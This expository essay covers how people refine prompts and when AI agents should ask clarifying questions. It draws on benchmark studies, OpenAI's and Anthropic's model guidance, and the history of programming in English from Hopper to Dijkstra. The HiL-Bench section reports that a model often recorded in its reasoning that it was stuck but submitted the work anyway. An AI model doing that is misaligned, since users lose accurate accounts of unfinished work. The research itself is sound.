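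A writer can't see an absent reader's puzzled look, so she has to make sure in advance that the reader should be able to understand. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this "distant responsibility", a term that fairly describes what the author of a self-contained prompt takes on. The shortening of repeated descriptions also depends on feedback. They cite an earlier experiment in which people shortened their descriptions less when speaking into a tape recorder.

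The director knew the target order throughout, so the experiment shows how conversation helps people find words, but not how it helps them discover requirements. Its lesson for prompting also depends on how long it takes to fix a misunderstanding. In the tangram game, a confused "uh" took a second, and the director could respond at once. A person who gives an agent a rough description may wait an hour to find out that it misunderstood.

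Some habits of conversation can mislead a model. Between people, moving on to the next point counts as accepting the last one. If the owner sees a bad merge and replies only "also add a postcode column", an ordinary listener would conclude that the merge was fine. A model trained on human conversation may well do the same, as Liu and colleagues suspected in the sharded experiments. She should therefore say what is wrong before adding anything new.

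The short names also work only for the pair that agreed on them. "The ice skater" means nothing to a third student, and phrases that the owner and the model settled on in one conversation are useless in a new session unless she explains them again.

### How people use refinement

Most people who continue a conversation with Claude use it to refine their work. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours that it associates with skilled use, such as stating a goal, specifying a format or checking facts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each behaviour was present. In 85.7% of the conversations, users refined their work by building on earlier exchanges. Those conversations contained an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest.

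| Behaviour | With refinement | Without refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | 54.5% | 30.9% |
| Gives examples of a good result | 44.4% | 21.8% |
| Specifies the format | 32.4% | 16.1% |
| Identifies missing context | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| Questions the model's reasoning | 17.9% | 3.2% |

The 85.7% figure doesn't show how often one prompt is enough, because Anthropic sampled only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded people who wrote a complete prompt, got a good answer and left. A longer conversation also gives a user more opportunities to question an answer or notice missing context, so length may explain part of the difference. The study counted behaviours but didn't measure the quality of the results. Anthropic's first piece of advice to users is to stay in the conversation, but it acknowledges that the findings are correlational, so they don't establish that this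 would help.

Refinement and careful specification seem to go together. The users who refined were more likely to have clarified their goals and given examples, although the data don't show when in the conversation they did so.

When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users specified more but checked less. They identified missing context in 15.8% of these conversations, compared with 21.0% of the others, and checked facts in 5.5%, compared with 9.2%. Anthropic points out that they may have tested the results elsewhere. But if a polished appearance discourages checking, people will miss some of the errors that refinement is supposed to correct.

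Experienced users seem to refine more. In the March edition of the Economic Index, based on a week in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users were more likely to work through a task with Claude over several turns, and much less likely to hand it over with a single directive. Their conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed, or about four points after adjusting for the task, model, country and other factors. But Anthropic used Claude to judge success, and people who got poor results may have left before reaching six months. Anthropic also didn't report whether the conversations with refinement were the successful ones, so the higher success rate may be due to something else, such as better first prompts.

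The number of turns also varies by product. In the June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in Claude's chat app and Cowork, its tool for office tasks, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic says the requests were similar. Many people therefore now delegate a kind of writing that others develop over a long conversation, but the data don't show which group got better articles. Users also took 1.53 times as many turns on work typical of the best-paid third of occupations as on work typical of the worst-paid third, perhaps because the more valuable tasks leave more to decide.

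The Index's "automation" figures are a poor measure of one-prompt delegation because Anthropic counts both single directives and exchanges with follow-up requests, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version.

### Comparing the two with real users

A proper test would give many people the same kind of task and randomly assign them to write a complete prompt or refine a rough one. The closest experiment, in *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), had four participants. Each tackled a complex task, such as planning a 30-day trip or specifying a mobile app, in two ways. In one, they talked to a language model as they normally would. In the other, a system of eight agents interviewed them and then wrote a long prompt for the model.

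Without help, participants needed between 1 and 12 turns to get a satisfactory result, with an average of 6.25. When a system interviewed them and then wrote the prompt, they all needed only one turn, rated the results higher and reported a lower workload. But the average total time was almost the same, at 44.0 minutes without the interview and 46.5 with it, because the system asked an average of 36 questions. The interview saved one participant 27 minutes and added 19 minutes for another.

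The interview therefore moved the back-and-forth earlier without removing it. This can still be an improvement, because the model doesn't have to redo anything when it gets an answer before starting work. For one participant, the interview also exposed a constraint that was impossible to meet, which took two rounds of questions to resolve. The study had only four participants, and Sankar and colleagues stress that the averages could easily change in a larger one.

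*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compares short prompts, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe", with versions that added a role or rules, the context and an answer format. Three operators tried both kinds and scored the outputs themselves on a scale from 0 to 8. The short prompts averaged 5.67 and the improved ones 7.50. The operators never followed up on a weak answer to a short prompt, so despite its title, the study doesn't show what a few corrections would have achieved.

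More turns don't always improve the output. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran controlled 12-turn conversations on generating ideas, writing code and solving maths problems. Ideas and code improved early, while in maths later turns also helped if the prompts asked the model to elaborate. After the first few turns, vague feedback such as "improve it" often achieved nothing or made correct answers wrong. Targeted feedback reliably changed the quality it was aimed at. This suggests that a user who sees only that something is wrong should work out what it is before replying.

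### The price of a turn

Because the model rereads the conversation at every turn, the amount of text it processes grows faster than the number of turns. Suppose that each user message has *u* tokens and each reply has *a*. At turn *k*, the model reads *k* user messages and its *k* − 1 earlier replies, or *k*·*u* + (*k* − 1)·*a* tokens. Over *n* turns, this adds up to

*u*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *a*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

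With 100 tokens per message, 800 per reply and six turns, the model reads 14,100 input tokens in total: 2,100 from the user's messages and 12,000 from its own earlier replies. If the user had put all 600 of her tokens into one message, the model would have read only those 600 and written one reply instead of six. Twelve turns would bring the input to 60,600 tokens, more than four times as much as six.

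The formula leaves out the system prompt and any attachments, which the model also processes on every turn. A 20,000-token spreadsheet adds 120,000 tokens over six turns, far more than the conversation.

Caching lowers the price because the provider keeps the processed form of text the model has already read and charges less when the same text is sent again. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, for example, the 14,100 tokens would cost as much as 5,550 new ones. Even without caching, the 14,100 tokens would cost about seven cents at $5 per million.

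Even in a single turn, a longer prompt can use fewer tokens in total. In Ghosh's comparison, the average total, including the answer, was 683 tokens for the improved prompts and 962 for the short ones, because the model wrote less when the prompt specified the format.

For most people in a chat, their time matters more than the tokens. An 800-token reply is nearly 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read, so six replies take about 12 minutes. The user also has to find the fault in each reply and work out how to describe it. With an agent, the user has to wait too. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to play a sound when it finishes, so the user doesn't have to watch, but the work takes just as long. Anthropic also reports that the extra tokens Opus 4.7 uses to reason after each user message improve its work in long sessions.

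### When to write a requirement down

A simple rule can help with requirements that the user has thought of. Let *w* be the cost of writing the requirement, *p* the chance that the model's default is wrong, and *r* the cost of repairing the result. It is worth writing the requirement in advance if

*w* < *p* × *r*.

This simplification assumes that the user can estimate all three numbers and will notice the error, and it ignores that an extra instruction may make the model less likely to follow the others.

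Suppose a chat answer arrives in under a minute, a requirement about tone takes 30 seconds to write, the default tone is wrong one time in five, and a correction takes one minute. A user who leaves the requirement out then spends an average of 12 seconds on corrections, so it is better to send the short prompt and correct the answer if necessary. Writing the requirement first would save time only if the default were wrong more than half the time.

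Now suppose an agent works for three hours, and a wrong default means starting again. With the same chance of error, omitting the requirement loses 36 minutes on average. Writing it still takes 30 seconds, so it saves time on average even if the default is wrong only once in 300 runs. This calculation treats an hour of waiting as equal to an hour of the user's work, which overstates the loss if she can do something else in the meantime. If she counts waiting at a tenth of its length, the break-even error rate rises to about one run in 36. It rises further if the agent can repair the result in ten minutes without repeating the whole job. Long runs are therefore a reason to specify the choices that are hard to reverse, such as which customers to delete, before those that are easy to change, such as the order of the columns.

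The calculation changes again if the error may go unnoticed. Let *d* be the chance that the user notices it in time and *L* the loss if she doesn't. The rule becomes

*w* < *p* × (*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*).

Suppose the owner needs one minute to write the rule that a blank email address matches nothing, and without it there is a 5% chance that the model merges the two John Smiths. If she were certain to notice the error and could fix it in two minutes, she would lose an average of six seconds by leaving the rule out, so it wouldn't be worth writing. But she would probably notice a missing row only one time in ten. If an unnoticed error means two hours with an angry customer, she would lose an average of about 5.4 minutes, and the rule is well worth writing. A tax calculation needs a careful prompt for the same reason, even though the model may produce it in seconds.

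She can't apply this arithmetic to a requirement that hasn't occurred to her, because she can't estimate the chance of an error she hasn't imagined. She can still make such an error quicker to fix by asking for a trial merge of 20 rows first, which takes one extra turn and may reveal the mistake before the agent spends three hours on the full files.

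## When a model should ask a question before acting

While merging the shop owner's files, a model could find two rows for John Smith with no email address, a case the prompt doesn't cover, and ask her what to do. Asking falls between writing a complete prompt and correcting the result afterwards. The owner no longer has to foresee every gap, but the model has to notice the gap and decide whether it justifies interrupting her. A user who requests an interview before the work starts has already decided that the questions justify the interruption.

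### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if it prevents more loss than the interruption costs. Let *G* be the expected loss if the model makes its best guess, *K* the expected loss if it knows the answer, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. The value of the question is

*V* = *G* − *K* − *c*.

Suppose the owner asks an agent to prepare her customer list "for the Christmas mailing". The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she means emails and a 30% chance that she means letters. A wrong choice would waste 40 minutes, and asking her would take 5. If the agent guesses emails, the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes. Her answer would remove that loss, so asking saves an expected 12 − 5 = 7 minutes. If the chance of letters were below 5/40, or 12.5%, the agent should assume emails and proceed without asking.

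The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking. Suppose it can spend a minute looking for last year's mailing, and whatever it finds will leave one reading 95% likely. The expected loss from guessing wrong is then 2 minutes, so looking and then guessing loses an expected 3 minutes, less than asking would.

The more likely reading isn't always the better guess. If preparing letters by mistake wasted only 10 minutes, guessing letters would have an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7 minutes, compared with 12 for emails, and the question would be worth only 2 minutes. The owner's rule to keep both rows if in doubt is based on the same reasoning.

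A question is less useful if the user may not know the answer. If the owner had only a 40% chance of knowing which kind of mailing her business partner had planned, asking her would save 4.8 minutes on average, slightly less than the time the question would take.

All of this depends on the agent's probabilities. An agent that is 99% sure of the wrong reading will conclude that asking is pointless.

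### Whether models notice and ask

Vijayvargiya's team tested this on 500 software problems. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took real reports of bugs and missing features from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection that human reviewers had checked for clarity. Each problem comes with tests that show whether the agent's code solves it. The experiment had three settings:

- In the full setting, the agent received the original report and couldn't ask questions.
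- In the hidden setting, it received a short summary without the important details, and still couldn't ask.
- In the interaction setting, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full report.

The simulated user answered only from the report and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information. All six models solved significantly more problems when they could ask questions than with the summary alone, by up to 74% in relative terms, but still significantly fewer than with the full report.

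The table combines these results with those from a second experiment, in which the agents received either a full report or a summary and had to decide whether to ask. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first column averages the paper's separate figures for runs in which the agent learned which files to change and runs in which it didn't.

| Model | Solved with questions | Share of full-report result | Right about whether to ask, neutral prompt | Same, best prompt |
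|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 74% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | not given | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | 60% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% | 54% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% | 69% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 48% | 52% |

The figures for the top two models are uncertain, because another passage in the paper gives 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.

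The gains in the first experiment depended on telling the agents in the prompt that the user had hidden details and that they should ask for them. Without that instruction, the models almost never asked, even when the summary left out nearly everything useful.

In the second experiment, the prompts all allowed questions but varied in how strongly they encouraged them. With neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries. With the strongest wording, this fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports. With the same wording, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked needlessly about 36% of the full reports and Llama about 93%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question. A line such as "ask if anything is unclear" may therefore help with one model but have no effect or cause needless questions with another.

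Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly 4 questions per problem, while Qwen 3 Coder immediately asked 6, including some it could have answered by reading the code. Both models obtained about the same amount of information.

These models are old, and newer ones may ask more readily. But the gaps should have been easy to spot, since the summaries omitted more than real vague reports usually do.

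### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps become visible only after the work has started. The shop owner's prompt looks clear until the agent opens the files and finds a column of blank email addresses. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing information or making the instructions ambiguous or contradictory. One database task uses the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is.

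To check that the gaps were hidden, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database instructions without access to the database. It asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access.

The benchmark scores questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a gap. A combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

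Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The next table shows how often each model solved a task at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then with the option to ask for what was missing.

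| Task and model | All information | Had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

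The drop is partly due to the design. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so an agent could rarely succeed by choosing a sensible default instead. An agent also had to resolve every gap, and one that independently found each of four gaps 61% of the time would find all four only about 14% of the time. Ordinary requests contain many gaps that a model fills correctly, so the recall figures are more informative than the solution rates. The models still missed between about 40% and 80% of the gaps.

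When the GPT models failed, they tended to act on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. Claude more often recognised a problem but didn't resolve it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. A better sense of uncertainty would therefore not be enough for Claude unless it also acted on it.

### Which questions matter

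A model that asks more questions also needs to choose them well. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined reviewers' notes on 112 badly underspecified software reports and found six kinds of missing information:

- what error occurred
- what should happen instead
- how to implement the change
- outside references, such as documentation
- the steps that reproduce the problem
- the software version and environment.

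To estimate which kinds of information matter most, they removed different combinations from 700 reports. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They calculated how much each kind contributed to a prediction of success, averaged over the possible combinations. Error information contributed most, with a score of 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098 and expected behaviour at 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so the order is tentative, but it makes sense because an error message often shows where the fault is in the code.

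A model should also ask questions that the user can answer. Someone who reports a bug can probably say which web address appears in the error message, but not what state an internal component was in. CLARITI is a small model trained with rewards for questions that were important, answerable, varied and not redundant. An agent that received answers to CLARITI's questions solved 36.8% of problems, the same as with questions from the much larger GPT-5. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per problem, and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

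Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Each question about a real gap earned 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1, and the model received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Leaving the final reward aside, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap. Together, the two numbers determine how much interrupting the user counts against asking, much like *c* in the formula for a question's value.

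After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general about when to ask. Another training method, *CLEAT* (2026), produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague or clear. *CLEAT* also found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ a lot in accuracy, so a model that asks often doesn't necessarily ask at the right times.

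### Early or late

In the Christmas mailing example, a question asked after the agent has written 300 emails saves less than one asked at the start. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of information at time *t*, before subtracting the cost of the interruption:

value(*t*) ≤ value(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

*C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. If the agent assumed emails in half of them, the answer can save at most 6 of the original 12 minutes, barely more than the time lost to the interruption.

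The researchers tested the effect of timing by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it at a chosen point, whether or not the agent would have asked. They did more than 6,000 runs across four models. The table shows the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The results for goals and inputs come from short tasks that use software tools, and the results for constraints come from code repair.

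| Information arrives | Goal, such as the kind of report wanted | Input, such as which data to use | Constraint, such as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. Gulati and colleagues say that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway, but their figures suggest a quicker decline. Receiving information about inputs at 30% raised the probability of success by only 0.03 compared with never receiving it. They also say that any kind of clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking. This is true of inputs in this table, but information about constraints in code repair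 still helped at 90%. Some of the groups were small, so only the large differences are reliable.

In another 300 sessions, the agents could ask whenever they wanted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every session was missing information, some of it harmless. Asking late seems the clearer fault, because a question about the goal has little value that far into a session.

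This is compatible with HiL-Bench, where an agent had to explore before it could find most gaps, because reading files commits an agent to very little compared with writing emails. An agent should therefore ask about the purpose of the work almost immediately, look through the material before making changes, and then ask about whatever it still can't determine.

### When the user doesn't know either

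The best source for a missing requirement may be the project itself. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, each with six models, on 163 real tasks from 31 software projects. The average task had 4.5 requirements that the agent needed to know but the request didn't state. In one task, importing a certain type of table removed spaces it should have kept. The fix had to leave imports of another type unchanged, which the request didn't mention.

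The agents had no user to question, so they had to work out such points from the code. They solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. In 46.7% of all runs, the main failure was in understanding the requirements or planning the change, before the agent wrote any code. Missed requirements were the largest single problem.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) goes further and considers users who are unaware of a requirement or mistaken about it. In one example, the checkout of an online shop keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the owner wouldn't help much, because she doesn't know this, but an agent can find it out by reading the records.

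The paper argues that an agent should infer the outcome the user wants from both the instruction and the project. In 100 real sessions with coding agents, 56% of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The agents could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project.

To test the idea, the researchers built TiGanEval, a set of 64 tasks with five requirements each. The initial instruction covers at most two of them, but the agent can discover all five from the code, the records or its own experiments. It can also question a simulated user, who reports a visible consequence after a failed attempt, such as a customer charged twice. The agent gets up to four attempts.

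Eight frontier models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks when the instruction was complete. With the partial instruction, their first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. After four attempts it reached 29.7%, while the best model reached 62.5%.

Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more requirements on the first attempt when the system prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence rather than follow it literally. Planning first didn't reliably help. None of the three models tested solved more tasks that way, often because the agent stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

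The researchers also examined 100 failures and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence. In 21 cases, the agent never fixed a violation that its own test had revealed. It did not need to ask the user a question in those cases, because it already had the answer.

The tasks favour inference because they were designed so that every missing requirement was discoverable and had one correct answer. Outside the benchmark, an agent may infer a requirement that the user doesn't have. It can assume that the shop owner doesn't want to charge customers twice, but if she asks for the newest phone number and the agent picks another one based on old call records, it has overridden her choice. When the evidence contradicts an explicit instruction, asking is safer than silently following either.

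### What the model makers want

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so changing the content would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the purpose of the request. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs, though not necessarily fix them.

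Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. During long unattended jobs, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It should take more care before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

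The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." The Spec also makes stating assumptions a default. If a wrong guess would be easy to correct, the model can go ahead and say what it assumed.

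OpenAI updated its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part covers how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants. This could let an agent ask fewer questions, since one that knows the owner sent letters last Christmas has less reason to ask about this year's mailing.

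Both companies therefore want the model to weigh the purpose of a request and the harm a mistake could do, and both let it judge when to ask. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Spec similar in practice to the old one, and argues that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older desktop example has the same weakness. It is obvious that the assistant shouldn't delete every file, but much less clear whether it should ask before deleting a week-old screenshot.

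### Annoying and needless questions

Questions can annoy people. A user delegates a job so that she can do something else, and an agent that keeps asking returns part of the work to her. Many of the questions are also needless. On HiL-Bench's software tasks, nearly three quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions concerned none of the gaps. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the simulated human replied "irrelevant question" to anything outside a fixed list, and a real colleague might have found some of those questions useful. That caveat doesn't apply to the Ambig-SWE experiment, where Llama asked questions about almost every report that was already complete.

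CLARITI's results suggest that training can help models ask better questions and avoid needless ones. CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 with no loss in the agent's success rate. It also helps to explore before questioning the user, as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

The annoyance is harder to assess. It belongs in *c*, but these experiments measured the value of an answer without measuring the burden of an interruption, because they relied on simulated users, who answer at once and never lose patience or give up. The burden also depends on when the agent asks. The owner may need only a minute to answer if she is already at her computer, but if she is serving customers and the agent stops work for an hour, the delay could be worse than the 40-minute mistake. In that case the agent could send the question, continue with work that both kinds of mailing need, such as removing duplicates, and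 prepare the emails as drafts if she hasn't replied. If it states its assumption clearly, she can catch a wrong guess before anything goes out, although the time spent on the drafts will be wasted.

The user can also tell the agent how inconvenient an interruption would be. "I'm here for the next ten minutes, so ask me anything now" and "I'm away until five, so don't wait for me" call for different behaviour on the same task, and the agent may not know which applies unless the user says so.

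## Whether ordinary language can be a programming language

When an agent looks up last year's mailing to find out what the owner means, it does something a compiler never does. A compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions for the machine, rejects any text that breaks the language's rules and gives every other text the meaning those rules lay down. Computers can now act on ordinary English much of the time, but an English text rarely determines by itself what the computer will do. People have argued since the 1950s about whether a text must do that for its language to count as a programming language.

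### The hope behind COBOL

The American mathematician Grace Hopper, who wrote one of the first compilers in 1952, wanted people without mathematical training to be able to program. In her *Keynote Address* (1978) at a conference on the history of programming languages, she recalled that engineers already shared a notation, so that "SIN" meant the same in Berlin and Tokyo, but office workers had no equivalent. Her group went through more than 500 business programs and found that about 30 verbs covered what the programs did. In December 1953 she proposed that people write mathematical programs in mathematical notation and business programs in English statements. Her managers told her that computers couldn't understand English words. She answered that she expected a computer only to compare patterns of bits, not to understand anything.

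To win over the managers, the group built a small compiler and ran a program that matched an inventory file with a price file, using lines such as "COMPARE PRODUCT #A WITH PRODUCT #B". They then made French and German versions by replacing the English words, and offered to run those too. The programmers considered this a trivial substitution, but the idea of a computer in Philadelphia that accepted commands in German alarmed the managers so much that the group spent four months promising to use only English.

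Hopper's language, FLOW-MATIC, became one of the main sources for COBOL, which an industry committee specified in April 1960. According to HOPL's *COBOL*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, the designers hoped that the English style would make programs largely self-explanatory. But the English was superficial, as the French and German versions of Hopper's program had already shown. *NonProcedural Languages*, an overview from the 1970s, notes that a formal language could be designed to accept "CALCULATE THE SQUARE ROOT OF THE PRIME NUMBERS FROM 3 TO 95". A user of such a language who wrote "work out" instead of "calculate" might get an error message. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his note *Programming a computer in English* (1990), compared COBOL to "a tank controlled by reins and spurs". He thought that natural language got its power from things like common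 sense and references to the past, which imitating its grammar doesn't provide.

### Letting people write freely

By the mid-1960s some programmers wanted much more than COBOL offered. Sammet (1966), in *The use of English as a programming language*, made "a personal plea" for programming in English, or in anyone else's natural language. Halpern (1967), in *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming*, defended the idea more fully and began by criticising COBOL. He called it "passive" English, because almost anyone can read it but only trained people can write it. He wanted "active" English, which users could write freely in the ordinary terms of their own field.

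Halpern's system was meant for professionals who could analyse a problem and design a procedure for solving it but didn't know any programming language. He wrote that the world could no more supply each of them with a programmer than it could supply a chauffeur to everyone who needs a car. The system would start with a small vocabulary, and its users would teach it new phrasings. However, it could only call on routines that programmers had already stored, so a request for anything else would fail. Language models have removed that limit because they can write the missing routine.

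Halpern also defended redundancy, which most programming languages make no use of. If two statements in a program imply that X has the value A and a third implies that it is B, he wanted the system to assume A and tell the programmer. Language models can use redundancy in this way. The Anna Lee example in the shop owner's prompt repeats one of the rules in a different form, so a model that misreads the rule can still get it right from the example.

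Several groups tried to build systems that people could program in English. Kessell designed one, described in *COBOL Language Implementation via English* (1976), that generated COBOL programs from a dialogue in which the user responded in ordinary English. Users of the system in Biermann and Ballard's *Toward Natural Language Computation* typed English commands and watched the computer carry them out on sample data, so they could correct most misreadings immediately.

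Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, studied how people write instructions when they are not given a programming language. He asked 14 students with no computer experience to imagine that they were file clerks and write instructions for a new colleague. One of the six tasks was to list employees who earned more than $8 an hour and were over 50. Together, the students left out only one necessary action in each of the two easiest tasks, but 54 in the hardest. They never wrote what to do when a condition was false, and 42% of their references to data could be understood only with information from outside the step.

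Human readers hardly noticed such gaps. Miller showed about two dozen people an instruction to check whether a person is over 50 and write down his name, and asked what they would do if he was younger. Nearly all said that of course they would go on to the next person. Miller concluded that a computer would need a lot of knowledge about the world to follow such instructions, and doubted that machines would have it soon, if ever. Language models have much of this knowledge. But while nearly everyone agreed on the answer to Miller's question, two sensible colleagues might disagree about which of two phone numbers to keep.

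In 2023 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, joked that "The hottest new programming language is English". He developed the idea in a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, where he described language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English, with the model itself carrying out the instructions. By January 2026 he was using English differently, to tell a model what code to write, which the computer then runs. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November, and that by December agents were doing about 80% of the work.

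### Dijkstra's argument

The best-known opponent of programming in ordinary language was the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In his 1964 letter *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC*, he attacked a compiler that combined mathematical notation with plain English. Dijkstra wrote that a human servant is useful "by virtue of his 'disobedience'", because he does what his master meant even if the order was sloppy or contradictory. The drawback is that the servant may do something completely unintended. Dijkstra saw the computer as the first servant in history that really did what it was told, so for the first time there was some point in being exact.

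He returned to the subject in the late 1970s in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short note also known by its number, EWD667. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An interface doesn't simply divide a fixed amount of work between person and machine. Communicating across it is work too, so a new interface can give both sides more to do.
2. Formal texts have to obey only a few simple rules, and these rules exclude many kinds of nonsense.
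3. In ordinary language, people can easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".
4. So there is no reason to expect that instructing machines in ordinary language would make life easier for people.

Dijkstra supports the second premise with the history of mathematics. He says that Greek mathematics got stuck because it used words and pictures, and that progress resumed in Europe only when people such as Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols. He credits those symbols with letting schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

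Halpern had disputed this view of symbols a decade earlier. He argued that if English is hopelessly imprecise, mathematics must be too, because mathematicians define their notation in words. But the notation is useful because it can be manipulated by rules, not because of how it is defined. A pupil can solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 by following two rules, without thinking about what *x* stands for, and no similar rules exist for rearranging an English sentence. Halpern admitted that mathematicians can't do without notation in practice. This advantage is largest when somebody has to calculate with the text, though, and the shop owner wants someone to follow her matching rule, not derive anything from it.

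### Which premises language models affect

Language models don't refute the first premise, but it was never enough to establish the conclusion, because it says only that a new interface *can* create work. Whether an interface does so depends on what the person would do without it. A programmer who could write six lines of code may well spend longer describing them in English and checking the result. The shop owner can't write the code, so she would otherwise have to pay someone or merge the files by hand. Halpern wanted to help users like her, and the note hardly discusses them.

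The second premise is unaffected. A compiler can still reject a program that multiplies a date by a customer's name, whether a person or a model wrote the program. The owner can therefore use a model to get some of the benefits of formal texts without learning a formal language.

Halpern described a limit to those benefits. He distinguished formal errors, which break the rules of the language, from substantive errors, which leave a valid program that doesn't solve the problem. Programmers can read their code for hours and repeatedly miss a mistake that they later call obvious. A compiler won't report an error when a program merges the two Reeds into one customer, because the program breaks none of Python's rules.

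The third premise is still true. *Implementations as Formal Specifications* gives an example from Java, whose makers described an important safety check in informal English. In 1999, two researchers found the description incomplete and partly wrong. Language models may make the problem worse, because a compiler stops at nonsense, whereas a model often interprets it as something plausible and continues. But the owner can ask a model to check her instructions for contradictions before it starts, which no machine of Dijkstra's time could have done in English.

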